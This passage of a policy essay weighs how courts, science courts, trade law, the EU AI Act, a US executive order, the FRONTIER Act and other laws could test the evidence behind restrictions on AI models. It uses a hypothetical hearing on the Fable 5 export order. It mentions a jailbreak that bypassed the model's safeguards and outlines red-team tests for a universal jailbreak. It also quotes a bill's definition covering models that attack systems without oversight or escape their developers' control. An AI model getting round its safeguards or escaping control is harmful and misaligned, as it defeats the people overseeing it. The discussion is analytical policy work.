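Jurs describes the criticisms that followed the 1976 report. In a letter to *Science* that September, Professor Earl Callen doubted that anyone could separate the facts from the other issues. Barry Casper argued that choosing which factual questions matter is a political act. For example, a hearing on an AI model would favour a ban if it covered only the attacks the model would cause, and release if it covered only those it would prevent. Mazur replied that keeping policy out of the discussion was never a serious problem in his trials. People could ask whether the chemicals at Love Canal had made the neighbours ill without deciding what to do for them. That answers Callen better than Casper, because somebody still has to choose the question. One solution is to let each side put the same number of questions to the court.

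Other critics said that advocates try to win instead of looking for the truth. But advocates already do this in interviews and press releases, where their opponents cannot cross-examine them. In Mazur's power-line experiment, some disagreements disappeared when the scientists reworded their claims to be less extreme.

Critics also feared that a court's findings would carry more authority than they deserved. The environmentalist Barry Commoner saw the proposal as an attempt to bring authoritarianism back into science, and the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin warned that readers would overlook the findings' qualifications. Researchers with minority views might also lose funding. The aspartame case suggests that officials can ignore such a verdict. Still, the danger is real for AI, because a finding that one version of a model is safe could reassure people about the next. Each finding should name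 the version tested and the date, and anyone with a new result should be able to reopen it.

The lawyer Richard Talbott pointed out that anybody who understands a dispute well enough to judge it has probably already taken a side. Choosing judges from neighbouring fields would partly solve this problem. A statistician who designs medical trials, for example, can tell whether a jailbreak test is sound without having an opinion about Anthropic.

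Speed is the hardest problem for a science court on AI. Nearly seven years passed between the objections to aspartame and the final decision. The audit of Searle's studies caused much of the delay, and the hearing took only three days. But the board then needed eight months to write its decision, by which time many AI models would be out of date. A court for AI would need a deadline measured in days, and it should take only questions that testers can answer by then.

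### Sevier's experiments

People may also reject a court's findings because they think its procedure is unfair. In *Redesigning the Science Court* (2014), the legal scholar Justin Sevier tested this with four online studies of imagined lawsuits. He compared two ordinary ways of handling scientific evidence. In the adversarial version, each side hires its own expert and cross-examines the other side's. In the inquisitorial version, the court appoints an independent expert, and neither side may cross-examine that expert.

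In the two parts of the first study, 142 people read about a civil case over a blood-pressure drug and 55 read about a criminal case over a dog bite. In both, people thought the adversarial procedure was more legitimate than accurate, and the inquisitorial procedure the reverse. Sevier's idea of legitimacy included whether a procedure gives people a voice and treats them with respect. A second study, with 241 people, confirmed that people thought the inquisitorial procedure was more accurate and the adversarial one more legitimate.

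Sevier then combined the two. In his redesigned science court, the court appoints an independent expert and both sides may cross-examine that expert. For the last two studies, 280 people read about the drug lawsuit under one of four procedures and rated it from 1 to 7. The average ratings were:

| Procedure | Preference | Accuracy | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesigned science court | 6.05 | 5.64 | 5.24 |
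| Inquisitorial | 5.02 | 5.09 | 3.82 |
| Adversarial, with experts from a court-approved pool | 4.31 | 4.32 | 4.75 |
| Adversarial | 4.04 | 4.23 | 4.78 |

The redesigned court was rated clearly best in all three columns. But the ratings measure how accurate a procedure seems, not how often it gets the facts right. The participants also had nothing at stake and did not know who had won, so the results are weak evidence of whether a company would accept a finding against it. The averages for the two ordinary procedures are almost identical to those in the first study's civil case, which suggests that Sevier used some of the same answers twice. If so, the last two studies are less independent of the first than they appear.

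His results still suggest a way to improve the 1976 design, in which each side presented its own evidence. If the judges appointed independent testers and let both sides question them, the public would probably trust the findings more.

### Peer review and expert panels in ordinary courts

Other scholars want to help existing judges instead of creating a new court. In *Overcoming Judicial Innumeracy*, Faigman (2025) proposes that independent scientists review each side's expert reports, as they review papers for a journal. The judge would still decide the case. Faigman thinks that most other remedies, including science courts, meet resistance because lawyers and judges value the adversarial process, and that peer review would interfere with it less.

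Faigman co-founded a company, JuriLytics, that sold independent reviews of expert reports to lawyers and judges. In one Mississippi case, it gave the trial court two independent reviews of each side's reports on auditing standards, and two more on causation and damages. The company closed in 2020. Faigman says many lawyers preferred feedback that supported their case, and several judges told him they did not want to hire a for-profit company but would probably welcome the service from a non-profit.

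Peer review would be cheap and fairly quick in an AI case. A reviewer could have pointed out that Anthropic's comparison covered only the tasks in the Amazon report. But a reviewer who only reads reports cannot find out what Fable 5 would have done with harder tasks.

Frazier's proposal in *How Courts Can Adequately Adjudicate Issues from AI to Zoonotic Diseases* (2023) explicitly covers AI. He wants federal judges to use their existing power to appoint technical experts, and would change the rules of evidence to let them appoint expert panels to assess existential risks. Judges who lack the necessary background knowledge, or refuse to acquire it, would have to step aside. The panels would help only if the case reached a judge who could review the evidence, which the export-control law largely prevented in June 2026.

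### A hearing on the June 2026 order

Martin (1977) defended Kantrowitz's model in *The Proposed "Science Court"* and applied it to an imagined case. The example below applies it to the dispute over Fable 5. All the test sizes, time limits and results are invented.

The judges are a cryptographer, a statistician who designs medical trials and an engineer who investigates industrial accidents. None of them has worked for Anthropic, Amazon or the government. The Commerce Department and Anthropic each send an advocate.

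The judges first have to turn slogans into questions. They can't test whether Fable 5 is "a cyber weapon", but they can test whether it completes a particular attack. They settle on three questions:

1. With Amazon's technique, could Fable 5 complete any attack task that other public models could not?
2. Could skilled testers turn the technique into a universal jailbreak within 100 hours?
3. How much less do security teams achieve when they have to use other public models?

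Each side files the evidence it already has, and the judges order tests to fill the gaps:

| Question | The department files | Anthropic files | The judges order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Added ability | The Amazon report, any government tests, and Anthropic's own claims about the underlying model | Logs of Amazon's sessions and its comparison with other models | 20 hard tasks, with 20 attempts at each |
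| 2. A broader jailbreak | Evidence of how quickly Amazon found the technique | Records of the attacks on the safeguards before release | Three unconnected teams, with 100 hours each |
| 3. Loss to defenders | Evidence of which other tools stayed available | Usage data and statements from security teams | A two-day trial with 60 security engineers |

Before the tests begin, the advocates exchange factual claims. They can probably agree on what Fable 5 produced for Amazon's researchers. Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing dangerous is too vague, so the judges ask for the narrower claim that Fable 5 will complete none of the 20 hard tasks.

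For the first question, testers choose tasks that Mythos 5 can complete but the best rival models cannot. Because Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, any failure on these tasks is probably due to its safeguards rather than a lack of ability. The testers also use known jailbreaks on the rival models, since it would be unfair to compare a jailbroken Fable 5 with rivals whose safeguards still work.

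Suppose Fable 5 fails all 400 attempts. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the true success rate is probably below 0.75 percent. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. The judges should therefore report that they found no added ability and state the highest success rate their test could have missed.

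For the second question, each of the three teams tries to get the model to comply with ten kinds of harmful request. If any team succeeds, a universal jailbreak exists. If all three fail, the judges can conclude only that these teams did not find one in 100 hours.

For the third question, 60 engineers are randomly assigned to use either Fable 5 or other models, with 30 in each group. Both groups look for the same 20 flaws in a set of programs and repair the ones they find. While the June order was in force, the department would have had to license any foreign engineers or testers.

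Both advocates then question the testers and each other's witnesses. The department's advocate asks why Anthropic compared models only on the tasks in the Amazon report. Anthropic's advocate asks whether anyone in government has ever seen the technique produce something a weaker model could not.

Suppose Fable 5 completes none of the hard tasks, one team finds a universal jailbreak after 60 hours, and the engineers with Fable 5 repair 14 flaws on average, compared with 12 for the others. These results would mean that Anthropic was right about Amazon's technique, but that the department was right to worry about what others would find. The judges would not choose between the department's options. It could reasonably suspend the model until Anthropic had closed the new gap, or leave it online if it thought that few criminals could repeat the team's work.

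If the advocates took three days to exchange claims, the testers ten, the hearing two and the judges three to write their report, a court that started on 13 June would have published its findings on 30 June. The department withdrew the order that day. The hearing would have produced a public record but would not have brought Fable 5 back any sooner. A science court is therefore better suited to deciding whether a restriction should continue than to reviewing short suspensions.

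### Claims the court could not decide

The judges, like CAISI, could not use tests to determine what the two sides had said to each other or why officials acted. An ordinary court or a congressional committee can compel people to answer such questions, but Kantrowitz's court would have no legal power. A public hearing also could not properly examine secret intelligence about who had gained access to Mythos.

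The judges could report what Fable 5 would have helped foreign spies or criminals do, but not whether those spies or criminals would have tried to do it. The government would still decide political questions, such as how much risk the public should accept.

The government might also have refused to take part. In every trial Mazur describes, the side that was losing the political fight wanted the hearing, and the other side had to be urged to join. On 12 June the department's order was already in force, so it had little to gain from a hearing. An AI law would therefore have to make participation compulsory. For example, a restriction could lapse if the government did not file its evidence within three days, and a developer that refused to let testers use its model could lose on every question that needed a test.

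## What current laws and bills require before a model is blocked

Courts, expert panels and science courts can test a government's evidence only if some law makes the government produce it. Existing laws and current bills differ widely on this. The comparison below asks the same five questions about each:

1. What allows a government to restrict a model?
2. Must it give written reasons?
3. Who assesses the risk?
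4. Can the developer respond and appeal?
5. When does the restriction end?

### Trade law outside the SPS Agreement

The SPS Agreement does not cover AI, but other WTO agreements might. Which one applies depends on whether a model is a good or a service.

A model built into a toy or a phone is part of a good. A hosted model looks more like a service, because the user sends a request and receives an answer. Open-weight models are harder to classify, because a disk with the parameters on it would be a good, but WTO members have never agreed whether the same file is still a good when someone downloads it.

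If the model counts as a good, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade may apply. It covers mandatory rules about product characteristics. Under Article 2.2, such a rule must not be "more trade-restrictive than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective", and safety and national security are both legitimate objectives. When a government assesses the risk, it should consider factors such as "available scientific and technical information" and the product's intended use.

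Article 2.2 of the TBT Agreement imposes a weaker duty than the SPS Agreement. A food ban without sufficient evidence breaks the SPS Agreement even if nobody can suggest a better measure. Under the TBT Agreement, the complaining government normally has to show that a less restrictive measure would work as well. Suppose a country has not studied the danger but requires every AI toy to refuse medical questions. An exporting country would probably lose if it complained only about the missing study. It would have a better chance if it showed that a warning to parents would protect children equally well.

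The same agreement requires governments to publish most draft rules for comment, explain them to other governments on request, and drop rules that circumstances no longer justify. Governments can skip the comment period in an emergency. But an order that takes one company's model offline may not count as a product rule, because it sets no characteristics that models must have.

If the model is a service, the relevant treaty is the General Agreement on Trade in Services. Many of its duties apply only where a country has promised to open a particular sector to foreign suppliers. Many countries made promises about computer services in the 1990s, long before companies sold access to chatbots. A government that breaks its promise can still defend a restriction as necessary for an aim such as public order, human health or privacy, and no article of the agreement requires a risk assessment.

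In the best-known case, Antigua and Barbuda challenged American laws against online betting. In 2005 the Appellate Body accepted that the laws were necessary to protect public morals and public order. But the United States could not show that it applied them equally to foreign and domestic companies, because another American law appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races. A country that blocked a foreign chatbot but allowed an equally risky domestic one could lose for a similar reason.

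The services agreement also requires governments to offer foreign suppliers prompt review of administrative decisions that affect them, unless this would conflict with the country's constitution. This would help an American developer blocked in another country, but it would do little for foreign users whom the United States cut off in June 2026, because the agreement mainly protects suppliers. If models were goods, the users' governments could invoke the older WTO rule against restricting exports.

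### Security exceptions and empty appeals

Even a strong trade claim may fail if the restricting government cites national security. The main agreements on goods and services allow a government to take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain situations, including an emergency in international relations. They also let it withhold information whose disclosure would harm those interests.

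The United States has long argued that each government decides for itself whether the WTO's security exception applies. A WTO panel disagreed in 2019, in a dispute over Russian limits on Ukrainian goods in transit. It ruled that panels can check whether an emergency exists and whether the measure is at least a plausible response to it, and found that Russia met this test. In 2022, other panels rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium, and the United States refused to accept the rulings.

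A plausibility test is much easier to meet than the SPS Agreement's evidence test. A government that feared that Chinese or Russian military intelligence might use a model would need only a real emergency in its foreign relations and a restriction plausibly connected to it. It would not need to trace how the model would lead to harm.

The losing side can also prevent a ruling from taking effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has had no quorum since 2019 and so cannot hear appeals. The EU, China, Japan and some other members have agreed to use arbitration instead, but the United States has not joined them.

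Some newer trade agreements could make it harder to gather evidence. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars a government from demanding a company's source code as a condition of selling its software in that country, except in a specific investigation. Mexico could therefore ask for code while investigating a reported fault in an American model, but a rule requiring every developer to hand over its code before release could break the agreement. It is unclear whether a model's parameters count as source code.

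### The European Commission's power to recall a model

The European Commission has the clearest power to take a general-purpose model off the market. The AI Act uses this term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them followed on 2 August 2026. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, describes the main tools, which form a rough sequence:

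1. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information.
2. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model if the documents do not show whether the developer has complied, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a serious risk that could spread widely. The Commission can demand access to the model and its source code, and can appoint outside experts.
3. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

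A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The next item, which covers withdrawal and recall, does not repeat this condition, though steps under either item must be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article therefore requires less evidence to recall a model than to order a better filter. EU courts would probably reject that reading, because EU measures must be proportionate and *Pfizer* already rules out precaution based on conjecture. Still, the Commission could remove the doubt by promising never to recall a model without an evaluation, except in an emergency.

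The developer's procedural rights come from an older product safety law, which the AI Act applies to these models. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and give the developer at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent, in which case it must hear the developer as soon as possible afterwards. The White House gave Anthropic 90 minutes in June. The developer can then go to the EU courts. But Article 93 sets no date on which a restriction lapses, so a ban could be indefinite even if the developer gets a fair hearing.

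The Commission has started with the milder tools. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

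The EU has limited capacity to produce evidence. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the AI Act's enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in at Hugging Face from a company's blog post, according to 高. If regulators learn about a dangerous model that way, the strength of their evidence depends partly on what the company chose to write.

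### Executive Order 14409

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409) dates from 2 June 2026, ten days before the order against Anthropic. It told officials to design, within 60 days, a voluntary arrangement under which developers could ask the government whether a model under development was a "covered frontier model", meaning one with advanced hacking abilities. Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom they could help choose.

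The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of what a model can do. The order does not require officials to estimate who would misuse the model, how well its safeguards work or what other models already offer. Capability tests may be enough for deciding which models to examine more closely, but they would be a poor basis for a ban.

The order contains an express disclaimer that its section on new models does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. The disclaimer covers only that section, and another clause preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore impose a licence requirement on Anthropic under export-control law ten days later without contradicting the order.

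The executive order also creates no enforceable rights, so a developer cannot use it to defend itself. A company that offered 30 days of access could not sue if officials took 60, or if they used what they learned to justify an export control. The White House announced an evaluation framework in August but has not published it, so outsiders cannot tell what happens when a model does badly. The arrangement is officially voluntary, but a developer that has just seen the government take a rival's models offline may not feel free to decline.

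### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of an advanced model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", and would set a procedure for doing so. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

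The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will, in a single incident, materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: help with a weapon in a way that is not publicly available, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. "Imminent" means only that the risk is present or impending.

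An order would go through these stages:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner.
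4. While the provisional order is in force, the Secretary may replace it with a final order lasting 90 days. This requires a written finding with the facts and the main reasons.
5. The Secretary may renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, each time with a new finding based on current facts.

A model could therefore stay offline for up to 135 days before the Secretary had to justify a renewal. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

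Parts of this procedure are stricter than Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. At the hearing, the Secretary must give the developer all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. The Secretary must also lift any part of an order that is no longer needed to prevent an imminent catastrophic risk. For example, if a filter made public release safe enough, the developer could ask for the model back, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer.

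### Gaps in the bill's evidence duty

The bill never requires a technical assessment before a provisional order. The Secretary must prepare one before a final order only if the department has already published methods that bear on the danger. This gives the department a reason to keep its methods secret, because it would have less to prove if it published none. Congress could correct this by requiring an assessment before every final order and requiring the department to explain its methods if it has not published any.

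The bill also addresses marginal risk by excluding from catastrophic risk any information that people can get in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model", the bill's term for a broad, adaptable AI model. Under this exclusion, a developer could point to the same attack code on a public website, but not to the same code from a rival chatbot. Anthropic's tests of other models might therefore have helped it less than it expected. A developer could still argue that help from a rival model is "publicly available", since the main definition uses that phrase without excluding foundation models.

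Like any fixed baseline, this exclusion stops developers from using each new model's risks to justify the next. But it could also let the Secretary suspend one model while criminals switched to an equally capable one. The Secretary should at least explain in the written finding what the restriction would achieve if the other models stayed online.

The Secretary also makes the final determination on challenges to his or her own orders, though a hearing officer whom the Secretary chooses may conduct the hearing. The Secretary must consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security, who cannot stop an order.

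Courts could not review a provisional order before a final one, unless the claim was that the power itself is unconstitutional. After a final order, a federal court in Washington could set that order aside if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. If the Secretary withdrew a provisional order or let it lapse, no court could review it in the ordinary way. Under these rules, the evidence behind the eighteen-day order against Anthropic would again have gone unreviewed by a court.

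The public might also learn little about such an order. The Secretary must publish final orders, with redactions where necessary, but need only send provisional orders to Congress, within three days. The bill offers an administrative hearing only to the developer, so Anthropic's customers would have no right to one.

Finally, the bill is meant to stop officials from avoiding the procedure by using other powers. Nobody in the federal government, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through this section, and a developer could sue over an order that broke this rule. But the rule applies only to orders that cite imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's June letter cited the danger that the models would reach foreign military intelligence. A future Secretary could use export controls, cite the same danger, and deny that it was an imminent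 catastrophic risk. Officials might therefore face fewer duties by claiming a smaller risk. The bill would close this gap better if it covered every restriction based on what a model might do or help someone do.

### Licensed verification organisations

The FRONTIER Act would also require each very large developer to retain an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. This duty would apply to companies that, over three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The organisation would have continuing access to unredacted records and report at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

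Such reports could give the government evidence it now lacks. A judge could also use them to see whether the government had ignored its own licensed experts. But the Secretary could issue an order without a referral and would not have to act on one.

An assessor that depends on a developer for work may hesitate to criticise it. The bill includes rules on conflicts of interest to address this, and an assessor could lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately protected. Yet assessors would be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This immunity might persuade more organisations to become assessors, but it also gives them less reason to be careful.

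A deeper problem with the bill's standard is that assessors can agree on a model's risks and benefits but disagree about how much risk to accept, which the SPS Agreement leaves to governments. Under the bill, risk mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose an assessor expects a model to save 2,000 lives a year through better medicine and estimates a 1 percent annual chance that it will help kill 100,000 people. The expected loss is 1,000 lives a year, so the model passes. Another assessor could use the same figures and object that the public should not face even a 1 percent chance of such an attack. Commerce could narrow the problem by defining acceptable risk more precisely in its regulations.

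The FRONTIER Act has had to compete for time in Congress. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to consider it in September and add rules on containing models (Kelley (2026), *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Another House bill, unveiled in July, would also authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia (2026), *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

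### American states and the right to compute

Most state laws on advanced models concern disclosure. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but does not create an agency that approves models. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois as the laws the FRONTIER Act is meant to displace.

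The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers over transparency, outside audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk, and from requiring approval before release to address that risk. It would not clearly stop a state from banning a model outright, and it preserves laws on how people use AI and on protecting minors. The section that makes emergency orders the only route binds federal officials, not state ones. Florida's attorney general could probably continue at least the part of his case about children.

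Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 limits the state government's power to restrict people from owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes. Any restriction must be "demonstrably necessary" and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The act defines computing resources broadly enough to include software and machine learning. Lawmakers in several other states have proposed similar acts.

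Montana's test is in some ways more demanding than the SPS Agreement's. Under that agreement, a government can adopt zero tolerance for a small food risk without persuading a tribunal that its goal is important. Montana would have to persuade a judge that its interest was compelling and that it had drawn the restriction narrowly. If the state banned a chatbot from all public use because it gave bad tax advice, it would probably fail to show a compelling interest. If it blocked a model that gave strangers control of hospital equipment, it could probably show one, but it would still have to explain why a narrower order would not work.

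The word "demonstrably" implies that the state needs evidence, but the Act does not require a risk assessment before the state imposes a restriction, so the state's lawyers could assemble the justification after someone sued. The Act also cannot bind the federal government, so it would not have protected Montana users from the June order.

### The laws compared

None of the measures below requires a full scientific assessment before every restriction. The AI Act gives developers a strong right to respond, and the FRONTIER Act has the firmest time limits.

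| Measure | Trigger | Written reasons | Assessor | Hearing and appeal | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical barriers agreement | A legitimate aim, with no unnecessary restriction of trade | To another government that asks | The restricting government | Governments can comment and bring WTO cases | When circumstances no longer justify it |
| Services agreement | An exception, if the restriction breaks a trade duty | No specific duty for each order | The restricting government | Foreign suppliers can seek domestic review | No fixed date |
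| AI Act, Article 93 | A necessary and appropriate measure | Yes | AI Office or appointed experts, if it evaluates the model | Normally ten working days to respond, then EU courts | No fixed date |
| Executive Order 14409 | None, because access is voluntary | No | National Security Agency decides which models are covered | No enforceable rights | Access lasts up to 30 days |
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | Preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | Yes | Commerce Secretary | Departmental hearing, with court review usually delayed | 45 days at most |
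| FRONTIER Act, final order | Written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Yes | Commerce Secretary, with a technical assessment if methods are public | Federal court | 90 days, renewable |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored restriction | No separate duty, but the state must justify itself | The state, then a judge | State courts | No fixed date |

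### Britain's missing power to stop a model

Britain has an expert body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), but no matching legal power. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in the country's rules, including no powers to restrict or halt deployment, no legal right to examine models, and no mandatory incident reporting.

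The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a public body and the developer assess a model's safety differently. A power to stop the model would let ministers act on AISI's finding even if the developer disputed it.

The report also calls for evidence of safety before release, stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, and a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. These measures would shift much of the burden of proof to developers. The committee says a government accountable to Parliament, advised by researchers, should decide what level of risk to accept, which is close to the SPS Agreement's position.

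The British government has begun to seek some of the powers it would need to gather evidence. In October it proposed an addition to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). An inspection power would be useful even if ministers never halted a model, because a developer subject to inspection has less reason to conceal a problem.

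On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. He also called for transparency, independent verification and a focus on beneficial uses. The transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a quotation from a letter in which AISI warned that AI's abilities could advance faster than people can learn to oversee and control them. AISI said it was "highly uncertain" about this.

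Such a warning is a good reason to create a power before anyone needs it. But it offers little support for using that power against a particular model, because it does not identify which model is dangerous or how. Britain could create the power now and require ministers to meet the evidence test each time they use it.

Enforcement would still be difficult. The committee notes that American and Chinese companies develop most of the best models, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Ministers could order a company to block British users, but they could not remove an open-weight model from foreign websites or from people's computers.

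### Mandatory vetting

Third Way, a centre-left American think tank, has proposed mandatory vetting of advanced models. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that vetting invites political abuse. Anthropic takes a middle position. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the process to be set by statute and based on technical facts.

Under mandatory vetting, a model stays off the market if the agency does nothing, whereas a model that can only be blocked by order stays available until the government issues one. The vetting agency may never have to give a written reason, and the developer has no order to challenge.

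This makes Cato's concern serious. An official could approve a friendly company's model in a week and ask a critic's company for another test every month. The critic's company would struggle to prove bias, because extra testing sounds responsible. The aspartame decision took seven years, partly for good reasons, but an AI developer could go bankrupt in far less time.

The lack of a vetting law has not kept politics out of model releases. Critics suspect that the June order punished Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon, and OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 after an informal request. A formal system would set rules for officials, so others could tell when they broke them. The disagreement is over whether those rules would prevent more abuse than the officials' new power would encourage.

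Deadlines would make the difference smaller. For example, every model might have to wait 30 days while testers apply published methods, after which the developer may release it unless the agency refuses and gives reasons. If a company produces a new model every 60 days, users would still get one every 60 days, but a month later than otherwise. The delay would hurt users, especially those who would use the model to repair software. But it would be the same for every developer, which leaves officials less room for favouritism.

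A missed deadline would then benefit the developer rather than the agency. An understaffed agency could run out of time and leave the public at risk, so the system would work only with enough testers. Congress might allow one extension, based on written evidence, for an open-weight release that could be extremely dangerous.

### An SPS-style treaty for AI

Governments could also write an AI treaty based on the SPS Agreement. Each country would choose how much risk to accept but would have to show evidence when it blocked a model, and other countries could challenge the decision. Burnham's government takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies for 2027, and the Commons committee is gathering evidence on an international convention that Britain could pursue then.

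The case for such a treaty is much the same as it was for food. A country with its own AI company can help that company by declaring a foreign rival dangerous, and a shared rule on evidence would make this harder. A country without a testing institute could also rely on a report from AISI or CAISI.

A treaty could also help foreign users. The SPS Agreement concerns barriers to imports, but an AI treaty could cover cutting off exports too. Under such a treaty, Canada, for example, could have asked the US government for the assessment behind the June order when a company with Canadian employees lost access to Fable 5.

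The argument against such a treaty is that exporting countries would use it to challenge protections elsewhere. Most leading developers are in the United States and China, so nearly every other country would be more likely to defend a restriction than to challenge one. Many of these countries have no experts who could write the risk assessment. They might also need test results that the developer holds abroad, as the EU did for the hormone MGA.

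An exporting country might get a ban dropped without winning a trade complaint. In a hypothetical case, a small country expects a ban on a foreign model to prevent $40 million of fraud a year, and the exporting country threatens a complaint that could lead to $200 million of trade penalties. Even if the small country has a three-in-four chance of winning, its expected penalty is $50 million, so it may drop a ban that was probably lawful. Trade pressure may have had a similar effect on Mexico's corn restrictions.

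The usual timetable for a panel would be too slow for both sides. If a panel took three years, as in the second hormones dispute, a wrongly blocked model would be kept out for its whole commercial life, and a country that was right to block a model would spend those years defending a decision that no longer mattered. The national security exception would be another problem, because the countries with the most advanced models are also the most likely to invoke it.

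Some of these problems have plausible remedies. The treaty could forbid complaints against short provisional restrictions. It could stop an exporting country from objecting to a lack of evidence that its own developer had refused to provide. It could also rule out trade penalties and limit an adjudicator to publishing a finding. This last change would protect small countries but also let a powerful one ignore the finding.

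The duty to disclose looks more useful than the right to sue. If any government could ask another for the evidence behind a restriction and expect a written answer within, say, 30 days, governments could spot weak justifications while the restriction still mattered. Exporting countries could question protectionism but would have no new way to punish it. Binding complaints would be safer once more countries had their own testers and developers had to share their results with all of them.
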